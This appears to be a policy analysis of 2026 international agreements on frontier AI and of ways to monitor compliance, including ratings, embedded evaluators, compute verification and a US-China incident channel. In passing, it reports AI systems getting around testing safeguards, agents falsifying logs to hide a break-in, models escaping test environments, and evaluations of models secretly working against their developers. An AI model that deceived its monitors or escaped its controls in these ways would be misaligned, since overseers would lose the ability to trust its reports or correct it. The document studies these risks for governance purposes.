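Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September. Their text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at the start, including those of Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) sets out its demands:

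- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before deployment as a requirement, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

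Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency can send inspectors into nuclear plants, but the signatories have not said what powers the AI body would have or where the thresholds would lie. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting.

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call by late November (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Most of the governments that signed host no leading developer, so mainly others would have to take the action they call for.

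Some critics, including Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, think a global agreement is the wrong aim for now. Spielkamp told the press that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. This would reach the companies that matter, but only if the US government were willing to do it.

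### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks on AI between the United States and China resumed in May 2026 after a gap of about two years. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", where "super intelligence" is its new name for AI in general.

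The two governments described the result differently. In the accounts quoted by War on the Rocks (2026), the United States described an incident channel, while China stated that AI "must be kept under human control" and expressed hope of jointly preventing misuse. Nobody has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. There is no enforcement or verification.

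A War on the Rocks analysis therefore describes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, so that neither starts a war by mistake. According to the same analysis, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly caused such a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

Trump and Xi met again in November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the US broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting mentions the new agreement. "Involved" could also mean very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic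 Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. As Bessent described it, the understanding also does not specify which incidents the two sides would report.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the US-China agreement, executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long. The Indian news agency IANS reports that it asks each company for oversight in four layers:

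- controls within the company,
- a safety team of its own,
- audits or evaluations by independent outsiders, and
- a committee of the board that tracks whether the company fixes the problems found.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no enforceable federal requirements. Its four layers are specific enough that an outsider could ask a company to name its auditor or the members of its board committee. But they concern how a company is organised, and a company could have all four and still release a dangerous model.

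The accord fits a wider American policy of voluntary access. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out licensing and does not mention testing directly. Testing takes place under separate agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Most of the leading American developers have therefore agreed to some government evaluation before release, but no law obliges them to act on the results.

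### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is the most detailed of the year's texts, and it is unusual in that both governments and companies signed it. It was produced at a meeting on 9 November that about fifty people attended in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. ABC Color reports that the French presidency presented it as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments for a coordinated international response, though companies had already made joint commitments at Seoul.

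The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three groups of commitments.

- *Evaluation.* The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially misuse in cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
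- *Responsibility.* Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support evaluation by qualified outsiders. They will also build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- *Information sharing.* The signatories will set up early warning systems and value closer agreement on how to classify incidents. Governments will give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

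The shutdown commitment is the clearest, because a company either can or cannot stop a training run. It also covers unreleased models, which the Council of Europe convention mostly does not. However, the commitment does not specify when a company must use its shutdown mechanism.

Other commitments have large loopholes. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that has never let evaluators see much could claim to be complying already. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires nothing in a country that has no such standards. They agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says that the French announcement contained no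 timetable and no sanctions. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the text lacked teeth. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared risk limits.

The wording of the Paris call changed somewhat between versions. In the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories seek urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list. The word appears only in the introduction, and none of the commitments that follow specifies who would verify what.

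The number of signatories grew quickly. Canada's list had six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but it had nine companies because it left out the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers shortly before 23 November, when President Emmanuel Macron cited 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Macron also argued that accepting the principles should be a condition of market access.

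Bessent joined the discussion on 9 November, but the United States still did not sign in the first days. Neither did China, Google or Meta, the other most important absentees. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they evidently do not object to all such agreements. That accord involves less disclosure and came from their own government.

### The Bridgetown call

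The United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017.

At the end of the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

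The framework is meant to help each country build its own safety institutions. Gill had explained beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and Guterres wants compatible national approaches, not a single model. The UN planned no negotiated outcome for the summit. The hosts' closing statement is a political appeal, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had promised to support it. A proposed fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the statement names no donors.

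Notification is of little use to a government that lacks the money to respond. Gill cited a World Bank count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as a condition of sale, whereas under the Paris Call developers would control the shutdown mechanisms.

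### How binding the agreements are

| Text | Who agreed | Legally binding? | Precision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Low | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | No | Medium, but each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include the US, UK and EU | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Low | Governments report to one another |
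| Paris summit statement (2025) | 60 countries, without the US and UK | No | Low | None |
| WAICO founding agreement (July 2026) | 29 countries | Probably | Concerns an organisation, not the safety of models | Not designed for this |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 32 states and the European Commission | No | Low to medium | None, though it proposes an institution |
| US-China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | The two governments | No | Low | None |
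| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | No | Medium | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 18 leaders of states and governments, 11 AI leaders | No | Mixed | Left to national authorities |
| Bridgetown call (November 2026) | The UN and Barbados as hosts | No | Low so far | None |

The texts that deal most directly with how companies build frontier models are voluntary, and the most firmly binding texts cover this least. No outside body can rule that a company or a government has broken any of the 2026 safety texts.

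### Which standards recur

Different groups drafted the five autumn texts, so the overlap between them is a reasonable guide to which standards are spreading.

| Standard | Call for Control | US-China | White House accord | Paris Call | Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Yes | Yes, in the Chinese account | No | Partly, through shutdown mechanisms | Yes, as an appeal by participants |
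| Testing before release | Yes | No | No | Testing, but not necessarily before release | Testing, but not necessarily before release |
| Independent evaluation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, "where appropriate" | Yes |
| Incident notification | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on capability or pace | No, though thresholds would trigger a meeting | No | No | No | No |

*Human control* has the widest support. Xi endorsed it in Washington and, if Bessent's account is right, Trump has accepted it for military decisions. But the phrase can mean that an officer approves a strike, that an engineer can switch off a model, or that governments, not companies, decide what to build. A government can sincerely support one of these and oppose another. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm is late in its emergence. Both critical states accept some version of it, but norms have tended to tip once a third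 of states adopt them, and the 32 states that support this one are only about half that number. It is also still undecided what states would have to do to comply.

*Independent evaluation* is at an earlier stage of becoming a norm, but it has unusually good support from companies. Google, Meta and xAI accepted it in Washington, Microsoft and Mistral AI in Paris, and OpenAI and Anthropic in both. They have not agreed on who chooses the evaluators or what a company must do after a bad result.

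*Incident notification* is also emerging. It is the only standard for which the American and Chinese governments have announced a practical arrangement, which gives it an advantage over standards that exist only in declarations. Its weakness is that it lacks a definition of an incident. If each side decides for itself what counts, an absence of reports could mean that nothing has happened or that nobody wants to report it.

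*Testing before release* is often mentioned, but only the Call for Control clearly demands that it be mandatory. American companies do submit to such tests, but under voluntary agreements, so it is hard to tell whether they feel obliged to or simply find it convenient. There would be better evidence of a norm if a company released a major model without outside testing and had to explain itself.

No norm limiting capability or pace has emerged among governments, though campaigners have asked for one. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the development of models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", but his framework did not include a limit. The Seoul commitments come closest, but they let each company set its own limit. Some companies have slowed down without any agreement. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei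 and Altman announced slowdowns in September, and that Amodei warned Chinese companies might pull ahead as a result. A company in that position has a reason to want the same limit for every company, but there is not yet a rule it can invoke.

None of the five standards has reached a cascade, and certainly none is a matter of routine.

### A path to hard law, or agreement on what costs nothing?

An optimist would say that in international law, governments that are unsure about a problem often begin with vague or voluntary texts, learn from them, and then commit to more. The ozone agreements became more precise in this way. The texts on AI have also become more specific since Bletchley, where governments merely encouraged developers to be transparent. They also build on one another, as the Paris signatories do when they cite the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork.

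The US-China channel has an encouraging precedent in the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries added permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose work later extended to cyber incidents. War on the Rocks, which tells this history, also warns that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement, the Vienna Document, in 2023.

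A pessimist would say that rivalry reduces every text to what its signatories can accept without giving anything up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both also value AI for global competition. The record since 2023 supports her. Both countries signed the vague Bletchley Declaration, but neither signed the more demanding Paris Call. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The common risk thresholds planned in Seoul would have been a step towards harder rules, but they disappeared once the hosts of the next summit preferred to discuss adoption. Binding law can also soften, as it did when the European Union decided in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

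The lack of binding law after three years is only weak evidence for the pessimistic account, since the hotline took 24 years to grow into a permanent institution. The choices of the two critical states, the United States and China, are better evidence, and so far they mostly support that account. As the texts have become more precise, both have stayed out of them. The optimistic account fits countries such as Canada, Norway and France better, but they cannot set the standard for models built in the United States or China by signing more declarations among themselves.

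Some of these commitments could still be hard to keep. Telling a rival that one of your models has escaped its test environment would be embarrassing and might reveal what the model can do. A company that publishes its evaluation results in a standard format makes it easier for customers to compare it with a safer competitor. These difficulties arise only when somebody has to act on the commitments, and most are only weeks old. The New York session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and Guterres's one-year deadline will give governments chances to make them more exact, though Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. Britain, which signed the Paris Call, plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, and both the United States and China are members. Governments could start modestly by agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident, because Washington and Beijing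 have already agreed to have a channel for reporting one.

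## What does monitoring add to a promise?

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but a government can report only the incidents it knows about. Monitoring means repeatedly checking somebody's behavior against a standard. It cannot force anyone to keep a promise, but it is useful to several groups.

The parties to an agreement need monitoring to decide whether to keep cooperating. Suppose the United States and China agreed to delay training their largest models. Each would wait only while it believed the other was waiting, so either might restart out of suspicion even if both had been honest. Monitoring also gives critics evidence, because a journalist or opposition politician with a published finding is harder to dismiss than one with only a suspicion. A government that has kept its word can also use monitoring to prove its good faith. Governments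 that cheat also say they comply, but they have much more to lose by letting inspectors in.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how it will be used. A rough compliance grade may be enough to embarrass a minister, but a government that is holding back its own AI developers because a rival has promised to do the same will want something close to proof.

### Can ratings alone change policy?

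The best evidence that ratings can change what governments do comes from human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into tiers, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list just above Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), asked whether these ratings led governments to criminalise trafficking. They counted only laws that covered both sex and labour trafficking, protected men, women and children, and set minimum sentences of three to five years.

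Fewer than 10% of states had criminalised trafficking when the United States started reporting on it, and about 70% had by 2012. The rise alone is weak evidence that the reports worked, since a UN protocol of 2000 also required its parties to pass such laws. But the American report rated only 79 countries in 2001 and added others as information about them improved, so Kelley and Simmons could compare countries already in the report with those still outside it. Using data for 2000 to 2011, they estimated how much being in the report changed the chance that a country without a law would pass one in a given year. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study survival times, and accounted for whether a country had ratified the protocol, its civil liberties, the share of women in its parliament and how many countries in its region already had a law.

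A country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking in a given year as a country outside it. Countries on the watch list were four to five times as likely, and Tier 3 countries seven to eight times. Even Tier 1 countries were roughly three times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep their good rating. A country's first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of passing a law by the third year.

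From 2004, low ratings could also cost a country American aid, but waivers meant they rarely did. The report seems to have worked even on countries that received no US aid, while aid had little effect on countries outside the report. Kelley and Simmons think ratings can mobilise domestic groups, embarrass the officials responsible, and sometimes prompt investors or other governments to react. For instance, when Pakistan came off the watch list in 2008, its interior ministry publicly took credit and said the removal had raised the country's international stature.

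Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the United States had picked countries that were about to act anyway. Countries entered the report mainly because they had a serious trafficking problem and enough information was available. Those with low ratings tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made them slower to legislate. The result also held without the European Union's members and without the report's first four years. They still say their statistics cannot settle causality, and passing a law is easier than enforcing it.

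Heritage Foundation's *How to Assess Human Trafficking in Asia* points out that US officials base the tiers on such things as prosecutions, help for victims and funding, but not on studies of how common trafficking is. A government could therefore improve its rating without reducing trafficking. Ratings also lose their influence if people stop believing them. In Solidarity Center's *Advocates Worry About Trump Administration's Human Trafficking Report*, Neha Misra, who works for the labour rights group, recalls that a low tier used to be embarrassing and warns that this pressure disappears if the tiers become meaningless.

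### Criticism from a rival

An average over some 160 countries can include governments that react the other way. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that criticism works better when it comes from a friend, because the target values the relationship. Leaders can present a rival's criticism as an attack on the nation and win support at home by defying it. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones finds in *Hostile Forces* (2022) that the Chinese authorities sometimes publicise foreign criticism of their human rights record when it looks hostile enough to rally people behind them.

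Both findings can be true. The United States rated its allies as well as its adversaries, and hardly any government thinks tolerating traffickers makes it more powerful. Frontier AI is much closer to the cases Terman worries about. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at the first official US-China talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

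Open accusations have fared no better. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models to train their own. China called this "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Neither episode involved a rating, so they are only indirect evidence, but China would probably also reject a US government scorecard of Chinese laboratories. An assessment that Chinese scientists had helped write would be harder to dismiss.

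### Scientific assessments

Two such assessments exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition of a review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Its contributors come from organisations such as the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, the Carnegie Endowment in the United States and Concordia AI in Beijing. The other is the first report of the UN's scientific panel, whose members come from all five UN regional groups.

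Neither report recommends policies. The safety report aims to bring together scientific evidence for policymakers, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, and the UN panel's co-chairs feared that recommendations would politicise their evidence. This precaution is sensible because governments that disagree about policy can still accept the same facts. If the panel had called for limits on training, Washington could have rejected its findings along with its advice. But without recommendations, governments may wait for better evidence. Tanner and colleagues describe the warning in the panel's own report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

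Both reports also find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a model. But they describe the field as a whole and do not check whether a particular company or government has kept a specific promise.

### What companies report about themselves

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of seven large advanced economies began in 2023, includes a voluntary reporting framework for individual companies. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes the answers. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted the following month.

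Government AI institutes can test models themselves. In November 2024, several countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, formed a network of their institutes to develop common testing methods. China was not a founding member. The institutes' budgets do not closely match the number of models developed in their countries. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at nearly $90 million. But British developers released one notable model in 2025, compared with 59 from American developers.

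Much of the best information stays inside the companies. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that disclosure rules do not cover the vast majority of information about how companies use AI to automate their own research, including the risks and any incidents. When a company publishes a safety report, it decides which tests to describe, and outsiders usually cannot repeat them. Even an independent test of a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it or what the model did on the company's own computers.

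A company can also be honest and wrong. During the Hugging Face incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models tried to hide their break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A monitor who relied on those logs would have been misled even if nobody at OpenAI had lied.

### Scores for company promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models with outside help, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the original wording to split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked.

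The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well may have good reasons not to publish how, and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. A high score does not show that the promise made a difference, because the company might have done the same things anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such a promise, saying what they have done and what they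 changed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and relies more on judgement. Its stated purpose is to create "reputational pressure", much like the trafficking tiers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, which runs from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

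| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) identifies the four companies that did not answer the survey, which are also the four with the lowest scores. They may be less safe or only less forthcoming, and readers cannot tell which from the scores. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's objection that the index does not suit a company that lets users download and modify its models. The Future of Life Institute, which rates the companies, is not neutral because it campaigns for a ban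 on superintelligence, and a company that dislikes its grade can point to this. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing, which makes it a little harder to dismiss the index as an American attack on Chinese firms.

The index is most convincing where it compares a company's present policy with its earlier one, since anyone can read both documents. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Few people outside the industry would have noticed these changes if nobody had been keeping track.

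It is less clear whether the grades change anything. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute itself notes that several companies did this as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Nobody has yet tested the effect of grades on AI companies as Kelley and Simmons did for governments, and doing so would be very difficult with only nine companies, all of them rated.

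### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They are to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished products and how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

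Anthropic's first detailed arrangement is with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

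OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while the company used them internally.
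- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask for redactions, but an unfavourable finding is not reason enough. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

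Unlike a scorecard, these evaluators can compare a company's public account with its internal records. They could also help a company prove its good faith, at least to people who trust them. But an embedded evaluator works at the company's invitation, whereas a bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should do this work.

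The team of evaluators is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His firm sells security services, but his point is hard to dispute. A bigger team would be better, and so would evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay. Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay them instead.

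### Checking computing use between rivals

The Chinese and American governments would each have little reason to trust evaluators invited by the other country's companies. Proposals for verification between rival states therefore focus on computing power, which is easier to measure than safety and depends on chips from only a few factories.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) collect the main ideas in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. They propose that governments limit the number of calculations in a training run, register chips and record each change of owner, and audit data centres. They also describe chips built to stay within a limit or to stop working without a renewed licence, but concede that such hardware is not ready for use.

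| Method | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has, and roughly where it is | What anyone uses it for, or how many chips smugglers moved or owners held before the register began |
| Inspecting sites | Whether declared chips are in place and how operators have connected them | Activity at undeclared sites, or what the chips did last week |
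| Checking workloads | Whether a large training run took place and roughly how big it was | What the resulting model can do, or whether it is safe |

The methods work better together. For example, inspectors could check the chips they find against a register, and a shortfall would suggest a hidden site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined hardware and digital records could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for a known data centre whose owner lets them in, but much less so for an undeclared site. Existing records would be a poor starting point for finding one, since the supercomputer dataset by Pilz and colleagues misses most of the world's capacity.

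Occasional visits would not be enough, even at known sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a limit of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ calculations a second, another figure they cite, would reach this limit in about 28 hours at full speed. Inspectors who came once a month could miss about two dozen such runs, so they would need continuous records that the operator could not alter. Those records would also have to show the size of a run without revealing the model, because neither country would let the other copy its best work.

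The same limit would also allow increasingly dangerous systems as training methods improve, because developers would need fewer calculations to build an equally capable model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts regularly lower the limit, using tests of what models can do. But those experts would have to judge capabilities, which counting calculations was supposed to avoid, and two rivals would have to agree on every revision.

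Verification could probably support a limit on large training runs at declared sites fairly soon, if both governments wanted it. It could not yet rule out a secret project elsewhere in a country, and counting a training run's calculations would never show that the model was safe. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements, which suggests that some of the tools are not available yet.

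### Can the US-China incident channel work?

The incident channel requires less of the two governments, since neither has to let the other inspect anything. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to notify each other.

Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law obliges AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed such laws. The White House accord sets no reporting deadlines and does not oblige companies to notify regulators. A presidential task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. Two bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident,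 and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally. Both had stalled by the autumn.

China has a different problem. It can already compel its companies to do a lot, and over four years its regulators have built a system of mandatory model registration and testing (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But according to Lee and Hedlin, several ministries and agencies share responsibility, and some lack the technical skill to judge an advanced model. Many of the people with that skill work at research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Beijing could therefore order a company to report an incident and still not know whether the report was complete.

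The channel could still help with incidents that cross a border, because the victim may notice them without any report. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could ask Washington whether the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack was not deliberate. Washington would have to get the facts from the developer within hours, so even the 72-hour deadline in the FRONTIER Act would be too slow. An American company would most likely cooperate if the White House called, but it might not yet know what its agents had done.

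Incidents that stay inside a laboratory are harder to monitor. If a model escapes its test environment but gets no further, there is no foreign victim to complain, yet this kind of early warning would help other developers most. Under the present rules, the other country would hear of the escape only if the company chose to tell its government and the government chose to pass it on, and both would have reasons to keep quiet.

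Earlier channels suggest how to keep this one going in the meantime. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) draws on the two countries' regular talks about accidents between their ships and aircraft, and concludes that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls off the agenda, which is reasonable given how the 2024 talks went. But regular meetings would not give either government better information about its own companies. For that, Congress would have to pass a reporting law, and Beijing would have to give its technical experts the authority to look inside the laboratories.

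## Who at home makes a government keep an international rule?

Other governments often do little when a state breaks an agreement, because punishing it takes money and goodwill and each would rather leave the job to another. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, expects foreign enforcement to be weakest against allies and important trading partners. In 2000, for example, countries whose preferential trade agreements included human rights clauses had economies less than a quarter as big, on average, as those of countries whose agreements had none. Yet governments keep many promises that nobody abroad enforces, and one explanation is that people at home make them.

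### Dai's model

The political scientist Xinyuan Dai develops this explanation in *Why Comply?* (2005). She notes that an international agreement has winners and losers inside each country. A limit on air pollution, for instance, helps forest owners and costs power companies money. Dai models compliance as a game in which a government that wants to stay in office has to deal with groups on both sides.

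Dai's main result is that a government's decision whether to comply reflects the electoral leverage and informational status of the groups for and against the rule. A group's *electoral leverage* is how much it can help or hurt the government's chances of re-election. Its *informational status* is how well it can tell what the government has done, which matters because a group can't punish a violation it doesn't know about.

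A simplified example with invented numbers shows how information can change the decision. Suppose a government has promised to cut pollution. If it keeps the promise, it risks 60,000 votes from people who depend on the power companies. They have a 90% chance of finding out, because they would see the bills for new equipment. If it breaks the promise, it risks 80,000 votes from people who want cleaner air, but they have only a 50% chance of finding out. The government can therefore expect to lose 54,000 votes if it keeps the promise and 40,000 if it breaks it.

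| Decision | Votes at risk | Chance that the group finds out | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 60,000 | 90% | 54,000 |
| Break it, with poor information | 80,000 | 50% | 40,000 |
| Break it, after a monitor starts publishing emissions | 80,000 | 70% | 56,000 |

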